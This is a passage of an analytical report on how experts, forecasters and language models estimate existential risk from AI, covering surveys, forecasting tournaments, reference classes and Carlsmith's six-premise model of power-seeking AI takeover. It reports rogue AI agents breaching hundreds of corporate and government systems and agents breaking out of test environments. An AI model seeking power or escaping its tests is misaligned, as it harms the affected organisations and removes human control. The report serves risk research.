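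*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of the opposite selection effect: surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could make their timelines too short. The effect on their risk estimates is less clear, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also think it more dangerous.

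### The unpacking effect

People often give a higher total when someone lists the parts for them. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. In a 1994 experiment, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group to estimate the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Another group estimated the parts separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. These three categories cover the same deaths, but the estimates add up to 73%.

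Tversky and Koehler suggested that this happens because people judge the description of an event, not the event itself. A general description such as "natural causes" brings only some of its cases to mind. A list reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. "Other natural causes" alone got 33%, more than half of what the first group gave to all natural causes.

For natural causes, the total rose by about a quarter (73 ÷ 58 = 1.26). If the same ratio applied to AI, people who put the total risk at 10% would give parts that add up to about 12.6%. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for AI, and a longer list of pathways could produce a larger increase. The increase could appear even if the pathways were mutually exclusive and everyone understood the definitions, so it would add to any double counting.

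The higher figure can be the more accurate one. More than 90% of deaths in the United States are due to natural causes, so the second group came closer to the truth. A list may remind people of causes they would otherwise overlook. But Tversky and Koehler also split unnatural deaths into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes, and this list made the estimate worse. The estimates for the parts added up to about 53%, compared with 32% for unnatural causes as a whole, when the true share is below 10%. Official records show which estimates of deaths are more accurate, but nobody can check the probability of an existential catastrophe this way.

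In the AI Impacts survey, a single part got a higher median estimate than the whole. This is odder than the unpacking effect, because in the experiment each natural cause got a lower estimate than natural causes as a whole, and only the sum was higher.

The 2020 survey can't show how unpacking affects the total, because respondents assumed a catastrophe had happened and divided 100% among the scenarios. Unpacking could still have moved probability from one scenario to another. If the organisers had described "misaligned AI takes control" as one scenario and split misuse into pandemics, cyberattacks and coups, the median respondent might have given misalignment less than 50%. "Other scenarios" got 20% without any description and might have got more with a few examples.

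### Twenty-four risks and a lower threshold

In June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues published a much larger survey of the parts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 types of risk in the AI risk repository. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing everyone else's ratings and reasons. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

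For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective measures. Without additional measures, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

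Adding these up gives at least 18 × 10% = 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the 18 risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.90¹⁸ = 85%. The published figures for the five most severe risks add up to 89.9%, which raises the sum for all 18 to at least 220% and the probability under independence to at least 91%.

Neither calculation is a reasonable summary of what the experts think. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the probability of at least one catastrophe, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the total would equal the largest single figure, 21.5%. The results are therefore compatible with a total anywhere from about 22% to near certainty.

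The definitions suggest a lot of overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. If the developer had released that AI too early because it was racing competitors, and regulators had failed to prevent the release, an expert could also count the attack under "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", so that one attack contributed to four of the 24 figures.

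According to the study's supplementary material, the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive and to cover everything. The repository may sort documents this way, since its creators put each entry in the single most relevant category, but the catastrophes themselves can still overlap.

A rough match with the three categories is possible for some of the risks:

| Risk | Closest category | Catastrophic harm, no new measures | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic measures |
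|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Accident or misuse | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Misuse or structural | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Accident | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |

The order of these risks means little because their confidence intervals overlap. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and the one for competitive dynamics from 12.0% to 21.6%. The experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so a different group rated each risk, and group sizes ranged from 34 to 163 across the study. Saeri and colleagues mention that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and cite evidence that experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

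When all the experts instead chose up to three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and power centralization second with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity score but was not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. How important a pathway looks therefore depends partly on whether people rate every risk or choose the ones that concern them most.

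None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. A financial crash that killed nobody could therefore qualify. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm at the highest level that applied.

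A million people is about one in 8,000 of those alive today, and $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output. COVID-19 passed both thresholds many times over without coming close to an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already seemed to cost more than that every year. They note that forecasters in tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, gave far lower probabilities for the same date, between 0.01% and 0.35%.

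The top level also includes threats to humanity's existence and "authoritarian lock-in", so some of each percentage may be existential risk, but the experts had no way to indicate how much. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks might be thinking almost entirely of expensive power cuts, while someone who gives 10% for misalignment might be thinking mainly of extinction. Cyberattacks could then contribute much less to existential risk than misalignment, even if they are twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

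It is also uncertain how much of the risk is due to AI. When the researchers announced their results, a reader asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. AI is now part of nearly everything, so if the probabilities would not change much, experts may be attributing to AI some disasters that would happen anyway.

### What language models answer

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question from the AI Impacts survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers and ran every query five times. The median estimate was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

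Kauk also had each model choose the most likely main cause from the four categories that Hendrycks and colleagues use. At their default settings, the models chose rogue AI, meaning loss of control over AI systems, in 88% of answers. They chose an AI race in 10%, organizational risks in 1% and malicious use in almost none.

The 88% is the share of models that named rogue AI, not the share of the risk they attribute to it. A model that attributes 30% of the risk to rogue AI, 25% to a race, 25% to malicious use and 20% to organizational risks will name rogue AI, and so will a model that attributes 99% to it. If all 241 models split the risk the first way, rogue AI would get 100% of the answers but only 30% of the attributed risk.

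The answers do set some limits. With four causes whose shares add up to 100%, the largest share must be at least 25%. If 88% of the answers name rogue AI, its average share is at least 0.88 × 25% = 22%. It is highest if those answers all put it at 100% and the remaining 12% put it just behind another cause, at nearly 50%. That gives 88% + 6% = 94%. The same reasoning applies to each of the other causes:

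| Cause | Share of answers that name it | Possible average share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 88% | 22–94% |
| AI race | 10% | 3–55% |
| Organizational risks | 1% | 0–51% |
| Malicious use | 0% | 0–50% |

Malicious use could rank second every time and account for almost half of the risk, even if no model ever named it. To find the shares, Kauk would have had to ask for a percentage for each cause.

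The prompt also influenced how the models classified mixed cases. It told them that the causes can interact and that they should choose the most important driver (the main-driver rule). It described an AI race as including competition that pushes people to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control, so if a race leads to a takeover, a model could reasonably choose either cause. The 88% may therefore reflect how models use these labels as well as what they expect to happen.

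The small spread is weaker evidence for a total near 10% than the same spread among 241 independent experts would be. For independent experts, the standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points would give the average a standard error of only 4.6 ÷ √241 = 0.3 points. The models, however, learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the AI Impacts survey and articles about it. In their brief explanations, 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train their models to answer sensitive questions in particular ways. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

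By a standard formula, if the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, then *n* models carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. The 241 models are therefore equivalent to about two independent models if the correlation is 0.5, and to fewer than ten even if it is 0.1. The real correlation is unknown because measuring the errors would require knowing the right answer. If all the models reproduce the same mistaken opinion, adding more of them won't reveal it.

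Some of the differences between models are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% for one at the highest. Kauk considers whether capable models might have some insight into what AI can do, but doesn't claim to have shown it. Price is a rough measure of capability, newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, and more reasoning barely changed the estimates.

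The similarity of the answers could also affect later surveys. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus about AI risk that doesn't exist among humans. If people consult a chatbot before they fill in a questionnaire, their answers could move towards 10% only because the chatbot's training data included that figure from earlier surveys.

### A direct question about the three categories

No published survey appears to ask people to divide existential risk from AI among accidents, misuse and structural causes. The 2020 survey comes closest, but it had no structural category and only 75 respondents. Saeri and colleagues say that few surveys have systematically compared different AI risks, such as misuse and malfunction. Their own study uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

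Such a survey would be fairly easy to run, but respondents would need a single definition of existential catastrophe, an end date, and a rule for classifying a takeover that begins with a race. The organisers could use the 2020 approach and define each category to exclude the ones before it. They could also let respondents estimate separately how much a race would raise the risk of accidents and misuse, so that they don't have to enter its effect as a third pathway.

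Each respondent should give both a total and its parts, so that the organisers can check whether each person's figures agree before calculating any medians. Because the order of the questions also matters, a random half of respondents could start with the total and the other half with the parts. If the first half gave a median total of 10% and the second half 15%, the difference of 5 percentage points would be an estimate of the effect of question order.

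## Forecasting tournaments, base rates and recorded incidents

Survey respondents face no penalty for careless answers. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to get more careful ones by recruiting people with good forecasting records, paying for accuracy, and making participants defend their numbers to people who disagree. Another way to constrain an estimate is to start with how often similar events have happened.

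Both methods work best when someone can check the answer soon. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert predictions by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. That doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

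Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams from their own group, moved into mixed teams, and read another team's reasoning before making their final forecasts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The answers to questions about 2100 are not yet known, so the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. People who do this well also tend to do well on short-term questions, but it is unclear whether they are any better at long-term ones. The method also rewards participants for predicting the crowd's view correctly, even when that view is wrong.

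In the table, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The totals come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the AI figures from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, and the pathogen figures from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
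|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI and engineered pathogens add up to 0.39 percentage points, out of a total of 1. The other 0.6 points, more than they gave to AI, would have to come from nuclear war and everything else. But medians needn't add up to the total, so this may not be what any of them believed. The experts' figures for the same two risks add up to 4 points out of 6, but these are even harder to compare with the total because AI specialists supplied one and biosecurity specialists the other.

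Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe in the table suggests that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, but only one engineered pandemic in 80. The specialists' medians suggest one in four for AI and one in three for engineered pandemics. So the two groups disagree about how likely a terrible pandemic is, and disagree much more about whether anyone would survive it.

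None of these figures corresponds to a single pathway. "Caused by AI" could cover a takeover or a deliberate attack, and a pandemic that someone engineered with an AI's help might fit two rows.

### Why the groups did not converge

The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce shared estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups still disagreed in most risk categories, despite months of debate and financial rewards for persuading others.

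The institute later tried again with 22 people and published *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. This time the question covered existential catastrophe, not only extinction. The concerned group, all of them experts, gave AI a 20% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about 1 point.

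This suggests that the disagreement isn't mainly about the next few years. If both sides can largely agree on what 2030 will look like and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, ordinary forecasting skill is little help in resolving the disagreement. Skilled forecasters don't all side with the sceptics, either. In 2022, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

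### Checking the forecasters

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

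All four outcomes reflect much the same fact, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one success than to four. This makes them limited evidence that the experts are also right about extinction. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps the experts expected more technical change of every kind, and AI was the case where this made their forecasts more accurate.

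Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute's most important finding here is that participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk. Knowing who has been right so far therefore helps very little in deciding which estimate of extinction risk to believe.

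The underestimation continued after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This gives superforecasters a reason to raise a low estimate of risk by 2100 if it depended on slow progress, but not if they expected fast progress and a competent response.

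### The newest panel results

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' forecasts without assuming either scenario, alongside forecasts from four leading AI models.

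| Median probability that AI causes a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The threshold is again the death of a tenth of humanity. The AI experts in 2022 gave 12% by 2100 and the panel gives 5%, but the two groups are made up of different people and answered different questions, so we can't infer that experts have become less worried.

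Without assuming a particular scenario, the experts gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute calculated AI's share of the risk in each scenario by dividing each person's AI estimate by the same person's total, which avoids the problem with adding medians. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

Some of this must come from how people classify mixed cases. The panel considered catastrophes that AI directly causes, which is close to the nearest-cause rule. A nuclear war that began because AI had made submarines easy to track might count only towards the total. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the non-AI routes as separate and substantial. Structural risk could therefore be counted in the AI estimate or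 only in the total.

The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention, since one model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. But their estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the benchmark can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, so it hasn't tested the models on 2050 or 2100. Their errors may also be correlated, as with the models Kauk surveyed. When the institute told each model to assume faster gains in capability than it expected, the forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That number is less trustworthy than the others because AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

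### AI-enabled epidemics as a worked example

A forecast for one well-defined pathway is easier to examine. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk, in 2028 alone, of someone causing an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Its memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives their forecasts under various assumptions about what language models could do and what precautions people took.

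In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Adding safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders lowered it to 0.4%.

Most of the forecasters thought that AI would not pass the virology test until after 2030, but a separate test showed that it already had. The 1.5% estimate also assumes other capabilities, so passing the virology test does not by itself make 1.5% the current risk. The forecasters' estimates of the effects may still be reasonable even though they got the date wrong.

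*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers with a different method. It considers only lone attackers, and combines historical cases with expert judgments and reference classes. Suppose AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

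An epidemic that killed 100,000 people, about one person in 80,000, would be horrifying but far from existential. It would have to be some 8,000 times deadlier to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, and civilisation might recover even from that.

To estimate existential risk, we also need to know what fraction of such epidemics would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. If the 1.5% applied every year for 75 years and that fraction were one in 1,000, the existential risk over the whole period would be about 0.1%. If the fraction were one in ten, the risk would be about 11%. Neither study contains evidence for choosing between these fractions, and the choice affects the estimate far more than the difference between 0.3% and 1.5% does.

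### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. Someone who wants to know how long a kitchen renovation will take can look up how long other people's took instead of working through their own plans. Forecasters call this the outside view. It is often more accurate than reasoning from the details, and Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually start with a base rate from a reference class and then adjust it.

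AGI has no obvious predecessors. In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, nevertheless collected classes to which it might loosely belong. He wanted priors, meaning starting estimates that people would then revise in the light of specific arguments. These are some of his results for extinction over 50 years:

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted mean |
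|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that they drive extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61–6.33% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.104% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

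He combined the classes in different ways and got priors for extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The mean for newly intelligent species is more than 1,000 times the mean for other alleged threats, a class that includes asteroids and bioterrorism. Someone who compares AGI to humans arriving on a continent full of giant sloths will therefore start with a much higher estimate than someone who treats it as another alleged threat.

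Even within a class, the answer depends on how one counts. Humanity has survived every invention so far, so the raw frequency of extinction is zero. Freitas-Groff avoids a zero with a standard formula that treats the starting point as if half a catastrophe and half a non-catastrophe had already happened:

estimated risk per invention = 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of threatening inventions that did not cause extinction. If *n* is 81, the risk is 0.61%, his lowest figure. If *n* is 7, the risk is 6.25%, close to his highest. He counted both individual inventions and categories of invention, so how he groups old technologies can change the estimate tenfold. Another common starting point, one assumed catastrophe and one assumed non-catastrophe, would roughly double both results. The record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have been left to record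 an extinction.

Critics call this kind of argument reference-class tennis, because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. That seems right, but it makes the exercise more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement. He concludes that the classes justify concern but mostly do not support odds of doom above 50%.

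He also estimated that AGI would control 5–60% of humanity's resources, using measures such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments spend. This range is much higher than the one for extinction, as one might expect if humanity is more likely to lose control than to die out. He thinks existential risk should lie between the two estimates. But the share can't be read as a probability, because an estimate of 20% could mean either that AI is certain to run a fifth of the economy, which might be fine for everyone, or that it has a one-in-five chance of running all of it.

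The essay is rough, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges. For AI's share of the economy, he lists a weighted mean of 30.5% but a minimum of 34.3%, which can't both be correct unless something is odd about the weights. His reference classes also mostly concern what AGI itself might do, so they provide a prior for something like accident risk but little information about misuse or structural risk.

### From incidents to catastrophes

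By October 2026 there was a substantial record of AI incidents. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) mentions that rogue agents from four companies had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. After such incidents, one can no longer argue that AI agents would never leave a test environment and attack real computers.

How much an incident should raise an estimate of existential risk depends on how surprising it would have been if AI were fairly safe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control, and in that case would expect a breach by 2026 with 90% probability. If the forecaster would have expected a breach with 60% probability even if AI were easier to control, seeing one raises the 10% to 14%. If that 60% were only 10%, seeing a breach would raise the estimate to 50%.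 People who expected careless testing and ordinary security holes all along can therefore reasonably change their minds very little, even if the same report changes someone else's estimate a lot.

Turning incident counts into a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of agents in use. Hundreds of breaches would imply a much higher rate if companies ran a few thousand risky agents than if they ran a billion. The count can rise because people monitor AI systems more closely, even if the systems behave no worse.

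Severity is the hardest part. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that a current AI system kills everyone by taking the frequency of "critical" incidents and assuming a distribution for how deadly they are. He labelled the method a tenuous and poor fit, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the share of incidents that kill more than *x* people falls in proportion to *x* to the power of −*k*, a pattern called a power law. Of all the incidents that kill at least 50 people, the share that kill 8 billion is then:

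(8,000,000,000 ÷ 50)⁻ᵏ

This is about 1 in 13,000 with *k* = 0.5 and 1 in 160 million with *k* = 1. The estimate depends on the value of *k* and on the assumption that one pattern holds from a train crash to extinction, and a few small incidents can't establish either. An AI takeover might not fit the curve at all, because a system taking control on purpose is a different kind of event from a system making a mistake.

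Some of the institute's panellists expected warning events to trigger protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a run of medium-sized accidents could lower the risk of a very large one.

The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. That is about 30 times the experts' 2% for a catastrophe by the same year. The median superforecaster gave the smaller event a 70% chance, even though superforecasters were much less worried than experts in 2022. Their scepticism apparently concerns how bad AI disasters can get rather than whether they will happen.

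Lower thresholds would give forecasters more events to check their predictions against. Harvard researchers, as described in the Harvard Gazette, define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If such events become common, forecasters can at least check how well they predict them. Harford thinks we might well learn something about larger risks from smaller losses. That may be true, but someone would still have to choose a number like *k* to get from those losses to an estimate of existential risk.

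### Base rates for each pathway

Misuse has the best records of the three pathways. Terrorists have attempted biological attacks, states have run weapons programmes, and criminals use computers every day, so researchers can count attempts, successes and deaths. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the figure for 2022. Forecasts of such losses can soon be checked against new data. The panel's experts expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But the data are most plentiful for the kinds of misuse least likely to end civilisation, such as fraud, which has thousands of cases a day. No attack has ever come close to killing a tenth of humanity.

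For accidents, engineers know a good deal about how often products fail, and increasingly about how often AI agents break out of tests, but no AI system has ever taken over a country. Freitas-Groff's cases of animals driven extinct by humans are about the only ones in which a more intelligent newcomer displaced the previous occupants.

Historians have long counted wars and lost democracies, which gives structural risk a base rate and let the panel forecast these outcomes in familiar terms. Two of the world's ten largest economies are authoritarian today, and the panel expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, it gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight, all democracies now, will have become authoritarian by then. In 2040 anyone will be able to count the remaining democracies, but finding out how many were lost because of AI would require comparison with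 a history in which AI had developed slowly.

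## Models that multiply steps or simulate pathways

A forecaster who has no good base rate for a catastrophe can break it into steps, estimate each step and calculate the result. Critics can then point to the step they think is wrong, which they can't do with a single guess. But the result depends on both the estimates and how the model combines them.

### Six premises for a takeover

The best-known model of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith breaks the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

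| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with very large effects | 65% | 13.5% |
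| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises. He was unsure of the figure, and his low and high estimates were 0.1% and 40%. He later raised his overall estimate to above 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises. Small increases in the first five probabilities, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would be enough to give 10%.

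Other people who scored the same premises disagreed far more. The outside reviewers' results ranged from less than 0.001% to more than 77%, while a group of superforecasters arrived at about 1%. Multiplication magnifies any general difference in outlook. Giving every premise 30% produces a result of 0.07%, while giving every premise 80% produces 26%, 360 times as high.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the wording. The third premise can be true even if careful developers build safe systems while reckless ones don't. Anyone who estimates the fifth premise then has to average over very different futures, such as one where safe AI helps people defend themselves, one where a disaster has already led to strict controls, and one where a system takes over too fast for anyone to respond. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested splitting the third premise into two estimates, one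 for whether anyone builds a misaligned system and one for how hard it is to build an aligned one.

### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI takeover, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can make almost anything look unlikely, a mistake he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, the forecast gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

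Multiplying the chances of several steps can give the wrong answer if the estimate for a later step doesn't assume that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and catastrophe needs three steps, each with a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because once the first step has happened, control is probably hard. That raises the chance of the second step to 82% and, if the second also happens, the chance of the third to 89%.

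People also avoid probabilities close to 100% because such numbers sound overconfident. Multiplying six steps at 90% gives 53%, but six at 98% gives 89%. And a catastrophe may not need every step on the list. For example, a company might deploy a dangerous system by mistake, even if deploying it never looked attractive.

Carlsmith responded to the charge by adding an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises. He argued that refusing to split up a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also checked which premises could be false in a world where AI still took over. The last three are true in nearly any takeover, which leaves mainly the premises about incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems. He didn't think takeovers without those two premises made up more than about half of the risk. Even at exactly half, the total would rise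 only from 5% to 10%.

An experienced forecaster added that good forecasters often break questions down this way, usually to correct the opposite error. After a clash between two countries, for example, people tend to overestimate the chance of war because they skip the steps in between. A list of several fairly plausible routes to catastrophe can also lead people to overestimate the risk.

A 2022 survey provides a little evidence about the size of the effect. In it, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated both the overall probability of a takeover catastrophe and the probability of each step. The product of the step probabilities roughly matched the overall estimate. This suggests that splitting the question into steps didn't lower the respondents' answers much, although people who answer both questions in one sitting may adjust one answer to fit the other. The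 match also can't show whether either figure is right.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They consider four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research into it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
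- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. "Destruction" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people:

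| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Two of their other figures need correcting. They write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between the two chances of destruction. The chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.4%, a ratio of about 3. They also report that someone who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working would put the probability of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

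Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then keeping the risk below 5% requires alignment and oversight together to have more than a 75% chance of saving it when the plateaus fail. The authors think the difficulties facing each safeguard make such confidence hard to justify. The arithmetic is sound, but a reader who takes those difficulties less seriously can consistently give a much lower figure.

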